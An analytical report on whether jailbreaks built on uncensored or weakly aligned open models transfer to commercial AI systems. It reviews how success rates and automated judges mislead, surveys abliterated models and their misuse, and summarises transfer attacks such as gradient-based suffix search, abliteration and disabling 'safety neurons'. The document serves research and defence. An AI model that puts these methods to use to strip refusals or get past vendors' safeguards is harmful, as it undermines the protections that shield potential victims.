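# From Uncensored Models to Real Targets: How Far Jailbreaks Transfer Between AI Systems

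## The three stages and how success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should block, such as usable instructions for a crime. Companies that sell access to language models train them to refuse such requests. Many also run a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Customers use the model through a production system, which also includes filters, account monitoring and regular updates. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model on a private machine and alter it, and no vendor sees how they use it.

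In a common account based on that difference, attackers develop a jailbreak on a model with weak or no safeguards, refine it against a commercial system, and then use it on real people, organisations or AI agents (models that act through tools such as email, a browser or a code editor). *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) states the underlying claim that jailbreak prompts carry over from open models to closed ones, so an attacker can practise on an open model and then attack a closed one.

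### What an attacker gains at each stage

Attackers can run trials on a private copy of a model unobserved, and they pay only for the hardware. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, classes this preparation as a separate tactic. MITRE's *AI Attack Staging* lists training proxy models among the techniques and notes that defenders have difficulty countering steps an attacker takes offline. An existing pre-trained model can also serve as the proxy, according to PromptRiskDB's *Create Proxy AI Model*, a copy of another ATLAS entry. Researchers use the terms surrogate or source model for the model on which someone develops an attack, and target model for the one they then attack. An open surrogate also allows the use of some search methods that need a model's internal calculations, which commercial vendors keep private.

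Testing attacks on the real system risks discovery. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that they lost access to their OpenAI account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for red-teaming (attacking a system to test it). Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) left commercial models out of *A Coin Flip for Safety* partly because harmful queries so often triggered account suspensions.

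Still, an attacker eventually has to face the production system, because the surrogate lacks its filters and latest updates. MITRE's *Verify Attack* describes a short check, through the vendor's interface or on an offline copy, that gives the attacker confidence to attack later. The check may take very few queries, which makes it hard to notice. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, also copied from ATLAS, records a red team that crafted its inputs offline, submitted them to the production interface to confirm that they worked, and then replayed them to accomplish its goal. Because the team had the target model itself, the case is evidence for this order of steps but not for the use of a surrogate.

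The last stage is the effect on a victim. Someone may use a model's answer against a person who never uses the model, as in fraud. Or an attacker may target an agent through indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it act against its user. Success at this stage means stolen money or data. Laboratory scores do not measure these losses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, caution that such scores compare a response with a written criterion and do not measure its capacity to do harm.

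### Surrogate, writer or replacement

This report discusses two kinds of weakly guarded model. An uncensored model is an open-weight model trained without refusals or altered so that it no longer refuses. One way to alter a model is abliteration, which suppresses refusal inside the model without retraining it. A weakly aligned model still refuses some harmful requests, but its refusals are easy to overcome. The standard example is Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak, their language-model judge rated 12 of Vicuna's answers harmful and none of Llama 2's.

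People run together three quite different uses of these models. As a surrogate, the model is the thing under attack, and its refusals are what the attacker studies. As a writer, it composes or revises jailbreaks for use on some other model, and its own refusals are merely in the way. Limbach and colleagues, for instance, trained an open model with eight billion parameters to produce attack prompts. As a replacement, the model simply does the job that the commercial one would refuse. A fraudster who gets a phishing letter from an uncensored model needs no jailbreak and has no target model, so a crime of that kind is no evidence for the three-stage account, however often it happens. (Uncensored models have respectable uses as well. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used one to grade responses in a comparison of methods for scoring jailbreaks.)

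A model that never refuses makes a poor surrogate because it complies with or without the jailbreak. If an attacker gives it 1,000 candidate prompts, all 1,000 "succeed", including those whose disguise does nothing, so the attacker can't tell which to keep. Automated search fails too, because no version of a prompt scores above another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, call a jailbreak transferable when success on the source model implies success on the target. Success on a source that always complies is no evidence of success on the target. When Angell and colleagues trained surrogates to imitate a target's harmless answers, they mixed in examples of refusal so that the surrogates would keep refusing plainly harmful requests.

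Transfer studies therefore mostly work with weakly aligned models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the best-known transfer attack, from 2023, was developed using Vicuna and then tried on commercial systems. It is less clear how resistant a surrogate should be. Limbach and colleagues found that attack writers trained against weakly aligned models were ineffective on much more robust ones. But a writer trained against an open Qwen model did slightly better on one guarded commercial model than a writer trained on that commercial model. They guess that the weaker model gave the writer more early successes to learn from.

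### What the percentages count

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The transfer rate is the share of attacks developed on a surrogate that also succeed on the target. Neither definition specifies exactly which attempts or attacks belong in the denominator, and an invented example shows how much that choice can change the rate.

An attacker writes 1,000 jailbreak prompts and tries them on a surrogate, where 600 succeed. The attacker then sends those 600 to the target, where 120 succeed. The attacker can therefore expect 20% of queries to the target to succeed, for an overall yield of 12% of the prompts written.

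Testing whether the surrogate helped requires trying the 400 discarded prompts on the target too. If 40 of them worked, an attacker who skipped the surrogate would have had 160 successes from 1,000 queries (16%) instead of 120 from 600 (20%). The surrogate would then have spared the attacker 400 visible queries but discarded 40 working attacks. If 80 of the 400 worked, the success rate would have been 20% with or without the surrogate, and the filtering would have been useless. The transfer rate is 20% in both cases, so it cannot show on its own whether the surrogate helped.

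The success rate also depends on whether a study counts prompts or requests. If the 1,000 prompts were 20 versions each of 50 harmful requests, the 120 successes could all come from six requests or be spread over all 50, so the share of requests broken could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. A universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works across many harmful requests, would spread the successes widely. Studies use the same name for both measures. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides violating responses by all responses evaluated. Many other studies count a request as broken if any attempt at it succeeds, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a researcher can raise this rate just by allowing more attempts.

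Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a method that varied how the model generates its text scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The first method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the rival drew only one. If each response to a request had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time, so the gap need not reflect a better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 to each unmodified request, with no jailbreak, and the judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model scored 88%, though with a different judge.

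Some of that baseline comes from test questions that are not clearly harmful. One of the 160 supposedly harmful requests in the earlier study asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests under "political activities" against OpenAI's policy and judged only one a clear violation. This is why the MLCommons benchmark reports a baseline unsafe-response rate, measured on unmodified requests, alongside the rate under attack.

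### The judge

With thousands of responses to grade, researchers usually use software to decide which ones count as successes. The crudest method searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every response without one as a success. Other methods use classifiers trained for the purpose or general language models that follow written grading instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and graded the results in three ways. Their language-model judge, Qwen3, scored each answer for refusal, specificity and how convincing it was.

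| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor help. But the language-model judge is not a gold standard, because nobody had validated it in this setting. The same model, Qwen3, had also reworded the requests for the persuasion attack, which it then ranked highest.

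Checks against human labels cast doubt on automated judges. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the real successes but also counted a fair number of harmless answers as successes. Three language-model judges made this mistake less often but caught only 6% to 65% of the real successes. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges performed close to chance on 6,642 human-labelled responses. This was a hard sample because it included only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, but the result still shows that many flagged responses are false alarms. Limbach and colleagues, using labels from a single human annotator, found that the worst overstatement of a success rate was 213%, meaning the reported rate was more than three times the corrected one.

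Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If $a$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes the judge catches and $f$ the share of failures it wrongly passes, then on average

$$\text{reported rate} = t\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

Two systems that both truly fail half the time can thus show rates of 60% and 46% under a judge that is right 80% of the time on each, if the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. Judge errors distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low, as it should be for a well-guarded target. If a tougher target truly yields to 12 of the 600 prompts from before, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures would report about 40 successes, of which about 29 are mistakes. Wrongly passing failures on the surrogate also lowers the transfer rate, because it adds prompts that never worked to the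 pool of "surviving" prompts.

### Low rates and many attempts

A low rate can still matter to an attacker who is able to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 0.5\%$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. A vendor that sends each request once in its tests would record a 99.5% refusal rate for the same system.

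The main reason to doubt the independence assumption is that requests differ in difficulty. If one request in 200 always succeeded and the other 199 never did, the average would still be 0.5% per attempt, but the attacker would break only 0.5% of the requests, however many attempts they made. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.1 and 19.9, for example, the mean chance is still 0.5%, and the paper's formula gives about 17% of requests broken after 100 attempts. As long as repeated attempts at any one request are independent, 39% is the maximum, reached only if all requests are equally difficult.

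Their method needs about 100 attempts per request to fit the curve. It predicted success after 1,000 attempts with an average error below two percentage points, compared with 12 for the naive method. They also found that the ranking of attacks changes with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was weaker than another on the first try but stronger by the fifteenth.

Repeated attempts may also be nearly identical. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which an attack produced a single fixed text for each request and the target ran with its randomness switched off, so a hundred attempts amounted to little more than one. Human attackers, by contrast, learn from each refusal, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first. But the vendor may close their account after enough suspicious queries, preventing further attempts.

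Judges' errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of their 50 unmodified requests 100 times. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the trained classifier for 80% of them and the language-model judge for 50%. In an informal reading by hand, the figure was roughly 42%, which is still high for a model that had refused all 50 requests when asked once.

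Finally, some attackers need more than one success in many attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a jailbreak as successful only if every attempt succeeds. A prompt that works nine times in ten is almost certain to work at least once in ten tries, but has only a 35% chance of working all ten times. An attacker who wants a single document can tolerate failures, but one who sells a jailbreak needs it to work reliably, and one who hides an instruction in an email to an agent may get only one attempt.

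## The supply of uncensored models

Anyone can download uncensored models for free from Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models. They are harder to count, because the library held some 700,000 language models by June 2024 and installing one to test it takes at least ten minutes. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore worked mainly from developers' public descriptions of their models.

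### Inferring safeguards from a model's relatives

Many developers don't disclose whether a model refuses harmful requests, but they often name the model they started from and the data they trained it on. Lin and colleagues use these details as clues to whether the model is uncensored. One developer, for example, wrote nothing about safeguards but named a training dataset known to contain harmful content, so the model was probably uncensored. It refused only four of the 55 harmful prompts the researchers tried.

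To apply this reasoning at scale, the researchers built a graph of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets. They linked two items when one came from the other through further training, compression, abliteration or merging (combining the parameters of several models). Using the developers' descriptions, they labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safeguarded, and sorted 171 datasets in a similar way. They then trained a neural network to predict a model's label from its own description and those of its relatives in the graph. The network flagged 11,598 models as uncensored.

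That is 68% of the graph but a much smaller share of Hugging Face, because the researchers found most of the 17,104 by searching for words such as "uncensored". The network correctly classified 99% of the labelled models it had not seen before, compared with 74% for simple keyword matching. Since the labels also came from descriptions, this accuracy mostly measures agreement with what developers claim about their models.

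The researchers also tested 84 of the flagged models directly and confirmed that all were uncensored. They drew 48 at random, 12 for each of four methods of making an uncensored model, and the other 36 were parents of models in the draw. Compressed copies make up three quarters of the flagged models but only 12 of the 48 drawn at random. All 12 were uncensored, but the error rate among compressed copies could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

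"Uncensored" is also a matter of degree, since the 84 flagged models still refused about three in ten harmful prompts on average. They answered the other 69% without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 safeguarded models. Phrase matching is a crude way to detect refusals, but GPT-4o also rated the flagged models' answers much more harmful, at 4.2 on a five-point scale compared with 1.9 for the safeguarded models.

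### What the count includes

The most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, from the French company Mistral. It is a base model, meaning that it has learned to continue a text but has not been trained to converse or to refuse requests, so it never had any safeguards to remove. Developers download base models to build all sorts of ordinary products.

Four older base models, from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families, are also in the top ten. The survey's average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total, and these five base models account for 50 million of them. Most of those 50 million downloads are poor evidence of demand for a model that will help with crime. There is still some reason to include the base models, since a criminal can use a model that never learned to refuse, and sellers on underground forums have claimed to run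 their chatbots on GPT-J.

The list also includes 8,647 compressed copies of models, which store the parameters less precisely so that the model fits on a laptop. Without these duplicates, fewer than 3,000 models remain.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched for terms that suggest altered safeguards and found 8,608 entries with 43.1 million recorded downloads. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary open model, had 38.4 million. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a fresh rented machine each day adds a download every time, and thousands of people can use one hosted copy without adding any.

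The newest survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), counts 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5 sorted the models and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the totals are approximate. Developers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated abliteration, and about 338 a month afterwards, an increase too large to blame on sorting errors. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024.

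### Why refusal can be removed

As a language model processes a request, it keeps a running list of thousands of numbers. A "direction" is a particular pattern of change across those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found in each of them one direction that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models comply with most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the direction helps cause refusal.

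This suggests that safety training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place and adds a check on its use, which depends largely on one channel. Anyone who holds the parameters can alter them to disable that channel while barely changing the rest of the model. On tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, the largest altered model in each family scored within 1.5 percentage points of the original. It did somewhat worse than the original on a test of resisting common falsehoods, which includes some questions close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

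*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline, including some that are ambiguous or beyond a model's abilities, and found clearly different directions for different kinds of refusal. Yet strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. When the safety direction was removed, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the groups unrelated to safety. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes, so a jailbroken model may still register a request as harmful while it complies.

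A smaller result from Arditi and colleagues is the most relevant to the three-stage account. They studied a jailbreak that adds a meaningless string to the end of a request, and found that it suppressed the same refusal direction inside a small Qwen model. If other jailbreaks work this way, an abliterated model lacks the mechanism that an attacker needs to practise against, which is a further reason to expect it to be a poor surrogate. So far, the evidence comes from one string tested on one model.

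### How far the altered models comply

*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports the highest compliance rates. Orr is a founder of Alice, which sells AI safety testing. His team abliterated six models and tested them with 110 prompts about weapons, malware, phishing, child exploitation and extremism.

| Test | Unaltered models complied | Altered models complied |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, abliterated models | 12.5% | 68.0% |
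| Lin and colleagues, retrained models | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Sokhansanj, mixed methods | 18.8% | 74.1% |
| Orr, abliterated models | Consistently refused | 96–100% |

Better tools may explain the gap between Orr's result and the others. Alice used the newer automated tool on models it chose, while the other two surveys tested models that hobbyists had already published, some of them badly made. The prompts and the scoring also differed, and Alice has a commercial interest in alarming results. Even so, one of its models went from refusing every prompt to answering every prompt, which is hard to explain by scoring alone.

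The 20 altered models that Sokhansanj tested complied with between 35% and 96% of unsafe prompts. The least compliant answered fewer than one unaltered model, a DeepSeek release that answered 41%. Model size made no clear difference. Some of the prompts would count as unsafe only under Chinese rules on political content, so not every answer was dangerous in the ordinary sense.

Removing refusal makes a model more compliant but gives it no new knowledge. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection is about eight billion parameters, small enough for a home graphics card. NPR cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. AI advances quickly enough that this difference may be decisive for tasks such as finding flaws in software. This gap in capability is the main reason a criminal who already has an uncensored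 model might still want to jailbreak a commercial one.

### What people use them for

Lin and colleagues found uncensored models in 52 web applications, 229 open-source applications and 32 listings on underground forums. Of the web applications, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 general chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code and 8 erotic stories, with some overlap. Erotica may dominate partly because two of the seven directories the researchers searched cover only sexual chatbots. On 29 of the 37 role-play sites, the researchers found characters that users could steer into depicting child sexual abuse.

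The open-source applications were mostly private chat programs with benign purposes. The researchers classify only 14 of them as malicious, all for role-play or storytelling, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. Their abstract refers to "hundreds of malicious applications", but the paper's tables add up to 57, most of them erotic.

10a Labs gives a higher figure for GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It classes 411 of 1,643 applications (25%) as malicious and the rest as ambiguous. It has no category for benign applications, so even document-processing tools, which make up 16% of the total, are counted as one or the other. The survey also identifies nine programs dedicated to generating malware.

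The 32 forum listings came from a search of 16,106 listings. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for paid criminal chatbots. Some of those paid chatbots run on jailbroken commercial models.

These are all cases of replacement. Neither survey reports anyone using an uncensored model to develop a jailbreak for a different model, or to write attacks on one. The surveys could have missed such use, because they looked for published applications and advertisements, and an attacker who works out a jailbreak on a private machine has no reason to publish either.

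The misuse that NPR describes fits the same pattern. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended giving up on jailbreaking and using the automated abliteration tool to get a model that does not refuse. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. Nobody has confirmed the claim, so it is better evidence of interest in such models than of any help received.

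One experiment comes closer to the three-stage account. Sokhansanj cites researchers who produced basic ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) with an uncensored model, then improved it with a more capable model that had safeguards. A criminal could combine the two kinds of model in this way without transferring a jailbreak, because only unfinished code passes from one to the other. The second model may agree to help simply because a request to improve existing code looks more innocent than a request to write ransomware from nothing.

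### Arguments over distribution

Any open-weight model run on a private machine offers privacy, including models that refuse some requests. Defenders of uncensored models often cite privacy first, but it is a reason to choose an uncensored model only when an ordinary one would refuse a legitimate question, as happens with some medical and security topics.

Fiction is a better example, since plenty of violent or sexual writing is legal. Lin and colleagues count erotic role-play and adult storytelling among "malicious functionalities". Many people who use models for these purposes would reject that label.

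Even people who warn about these models accept some professional uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, an American counterterrorism research consortium, suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Researchers also need altered models. Arditi and colleagues had to switch off refusal to show what controls it. But a laboratory or a police force can alter a model for its own use without publishing the result.

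Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, compares AI to a search engine and objects that a handful of companies decide what everyone else may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. Hunter worries that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can encourage its user. He has seen abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further towards violence.

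It is also unclear what a ban on distribution would achieve. According to 10a Labs, three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a platform could disrupt much of the supply by acting against them. But Lin and colleagues found a third of their flagged models on other platforms as well, and Weidmann is preparing in case Hugging Face removes abliterated models. Anyone can now make an uncensored model at home from an ordinary open-weight one. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that their discovery did not substantially change the risk of releasing open weights, because people could already remove safeguards by retraining.

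Convenience still matters. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models and at about the time existing models became easier to install. Taking down ready-made copies might therefore deter casual users, though probably not determined ones. To hinder determined users, developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data, since removing a model's refusals cannot give it knowledge it never had. Early research cited by NPR suggests that this reduces harmful answers about biological weapons. It only works before release, because developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

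## Transfer rates from the 2023 suffix attack to 2026

None of the surveys of uncensored models found anyone developing a jailbreak on one model for use on another. The evidence that this works comes from lab experiments in which researchers develop an attack on an open-weight model and count how often it succeeds on a closed one. These experiments test the step from the first stage of the three-stage account to the second, but they can't test the third stage because they involve no victims.

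### The 2023 attack

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described the best-known transfer attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They looked for a suffix, a short string of text that would make a model comply when added to almost any harmful request. The suffix can look like gibberish to people because it only has to affect the model.

The search for a suffix looks for a string that makes the model more likely to open its answer by agreeing, since a model that has begun to agree will usually go on to answer. The search starts from an arbitrary string. At each step it uses the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output, to find promising replacements for single words or word fragments. It then tests a batch of these replacements and keeps the best one. The search needs an open-weight model because it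 uses gradients.

A suffix that works for one request on one model might not work anywhere else. Zou and colleagues therefore searched for a suffix that worked on 25 requests and several models at once. In simplified form, they looked for the suffix $s$ that minimises

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{j=1}^{25} -\log p_m(y_j \mid x_j, s),$$

where $x_j$ is a harmful request, $y_j$ is an opening that agrees to it, and $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to that opening. Each term is large when a model is unlikely to agree, so a suffix has to work on most of the requests and models to score well.

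The researchers produced two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and a third using Vicuna and two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They added the suffixes to 388 new requests, which they sent to five commercial models.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
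| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these prompts succeeds | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row has the highest rates because the attacker gets four chances at each request, one with each of the three suffixes and one with all three joined together. Google's PaLM 2 faced more attempts than the others because the researchers left its randomness on and checked eight responses to each prompt. The attack could therefore draw up to 32 responses to a request before it counted as a failure.

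The four prompts often failed on the same requests. If they had succeeded independently on GPT-4, the three rates in the table alone would imply that at least one prompt worked on 65% or more of the requests. The actual figure was 47%. GPT-4 also answered 8% of the requests without any suffix, so the attack may not have caused all of its answers.

The paper gives different figures for the same results. Its introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while a later summary reports 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4. The figures in the table are safer to use because the paper explains what they count.

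It is less clear how the researchers judged success. They say that the model had to make a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, and that deciding this may take human judgement. But *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) describes the measure as a search for stock refusal phrases and calls it brittle. This measure may have inflated these rates, as it did in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues.

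### The gap between the two Claude models

With four chances per request, the attack succeeded on about 186 of the 388 requests against Claude 1 and only eight against Claude 2. The comparison mixes two kinds of model, because "Claude 1" in the table is Claude Instant 1, which Anthropic sold as a faster and cheaper alternative to its main model. Anthropic may also have learned to train a more resistant model.

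Zou and colleagues suggest that a content filter may have protected Claude, since the chat website often refused to produce any text. They add that the filter did not apply to the API, the interface that programmers use. They probably ran their tests through the API, because they set Claude's randomness to zero, which users can normally do only there. The filter therefore probably explains little of the gap.

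"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" gives another explanation for why the GPT models were easier to attack than Claude 2. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it may share ChatGPT's weaknesses. This can't explain why two Anthropic models differed so much.

The success rate against Claude 1 depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Suffixes built using Vicuna alone succeeded on at most 2.6% of requests, while the suffix built using both Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded on 37.6%. Tests with only the Vicuna suffixes would have made Claude 1 look nearly immune. The 2.1% for Claude 2 could in principle also understate its vulnerability, although adding Guanaco made almost no difference to that rate.

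The low rate for Claude 2 also comes from a fully automatic attack. When the researchers added a preparatory step by hand, Claude 2 complied in at least one case where the suffix alone had failed. On GPT-3.5, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request for which the suffixes had failed, and the model then complied with nearly all of them. This manual work is a small-scale example of the second stage in the three-stage account.

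Another result shows why an attacker might need that stage. As the search went on, the suffix kept improving on the surrogates, but its success on other models rose and then fell because it had begun to exploit peculiarities of the surrogates. An attacker who looked only at the surrogates would not know when to stop. To find out, the attacker would have to try the suffix on the target, or at least on another model that the search had not used.

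### The retest on open models

Meade and colleagues tested how reliably such suffixes transfer. They ran the search three times on each of three groups of surrogates from the 2023 paper and tried the nine resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They used Llama-Guard, an open safeguard classifier, to classify each response as harmful or not. They then subtracted each model's success rate without the suffix from its rate with it, to avoid crediting the attack with harmful responses the model would have given anyway.

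The results depended heavily on how developers had trained the target. Some models learn to refuse only by imitating example answers, while others go through preference training, which rewards a model for producing the better of several answers. On three preference-trained models, including the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the mean effect of the suffixes was zero. Because Meade and colleagues counted any fall in the success rate as zero, none of the nine suffixes can have raised it. Zou and colleagues had listed Llama 2 among the models their attack could break.

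Searching directly on preference-trained models did not help much. Suffixes found using the larger Llama 2 model raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only four percentage points, or one of the 25 requests tested. Suffixes found on either Llama 2 model failed on the other. Even on the smaller model, direct search had a small effect that varied widely between runs, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported that a single suffix worked on 84% of new requests.

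Imitation-trained models were much easier targets, which was hard to predict from their behaviour on plain requests. Meade and colleagues trained one such model to copy the answers of Llama 2. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, compared with 1.0% for Starling, a preference-trained model. Yet the search found effective suffixes for the imitation model within its first few steps, while Starling resisted for far longer. Vicuna is also imitation-trained, so an attacker who develops suffixes on it is working with the easier kind of target. Most of the models in the 2023 paper on which the attack almost always succeeded were small open models of that period.

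The retest may understate the danger. The researchers cut off each response after 64 tokens, or about 50 words, which might hide harm that appears later. They also tried only one attack method, and 25 requests may be too few to detect a small effect.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, using the original phrase matching, but found little transfer to GPT-4. They warn against reading much into either result, because OpenAI may have changed its models since the original study. Zou and colleagues had told the company about the attack before publishing it. Meade and colleagues dispute that the search finds transferable suffixes in most runs, or that a suffix from one group of surrogates works on most other models, but they do not deny that such suffixes exist.

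The average over several runs is the right measure of whether transfer is a general property of these attacks. The best run matters more to an attacker, who can discard failures and keep the one suffix that works. But the attacker has to find that suffix first, and the 2023 figures don't account for the attempts this takes. They are either results for the better of two suffixes or counts of any success among four, after all of them were tried on the target.

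### Three studies from 2026

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the widest recent comparison. They trained a language model to draft attacks covering 169 combinations of harm, setting and technique. They then improved the drafts using a single surrogate, the open model Qwen2.5-14B, by adjusting the numbers that represent some of each prompt's words inside that model. Sending the results to another model requires converting them back to ordinary text, which lowered the average success rate from 37.1% to 30.3% in a check on the surrogate.

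The researchers ran two versions of the search. One favoured prompts whose effect would survive small changes, and the other favoured prompts where a small change could switch the model between refusing and complying. The second did worse on the surrogate in most tests but transferred better to every target. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, 25.5% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 16.1% for the first. In 2023, too, the attack that did best on the surrogate was not the one that transferred best.

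Wu and colleagues report the mean of the two versions, which is 20.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who knew which version transferred better would instead get 25.5%. One who tried both versions on every request would succeed on between 25.5% and 41.6% of requests, depending on how often both versions worked on the same request.

The paper's "transfer success rate" is also just the attack success rate on the target. It includes attacks that had already failed on the surrogate, so the rate among attacks that worked there could be higher. Readers can't reliably calculate that rate from the published averages, partly because the first version's success rate on the surrogate was 42%, 65% or 72%, depending on the experiment.

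Some of the successes also don't depend on searching against the surrogate. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open target, the first drafts succeeded 21.4% of the time before any search. After the search on Qwen, the two versions averaged 41.2%, so about half of the final rate was achievable without the search. If the same holds for the closed models, much of the transfer rate to them comes from the quality of the first drafts.

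*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of surrogate, a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order. It can therefore work backwards from an answer to a prompt that might have produced it. The researchers gave LLaDA, an open diffusion model, a harmful answer and had it fill in the prompt. At each pass, they steered it away from wording that activated its "safety neurons", the small set of internal units most closely associated with refusal.

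This method uses both a censored and an uncensored model. The researchers switched off some of LLaDA's safety neurons to obtain the harmful answer, much as abliteration suppresses refusal, then switched them back on for the search. They ranked the prompts by how much of the safety mechanism they had to disable before LLaDA complied. They couldn't have ranked prompts this way with a fully uncensored model. Of the transfer studies here, this one comes closest to the popular picture of an attacker using an uncensored model to prepare an attack on a commercial one.

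The search sends no queries to the target and takes 20 runs per request. The paper reports success rates of 74.3% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 83.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers also attacked GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, so the Gemini figures are selected results and not an average over commercial models.

Dumitrescu and colleagues also use the word "transfer" for a second experiment. They located the safety neurons in Qwen2.5 and switched off the neurons in the same positions in Dream, a diffusion model whose developers started from Qwen2.5's parameters. Dream's rate of harmful compliance rose from 1.9% to 73.2%. This is a quick way to make an uncensored model, but it requires access to the target's parameters, so it can't work on a closed system.

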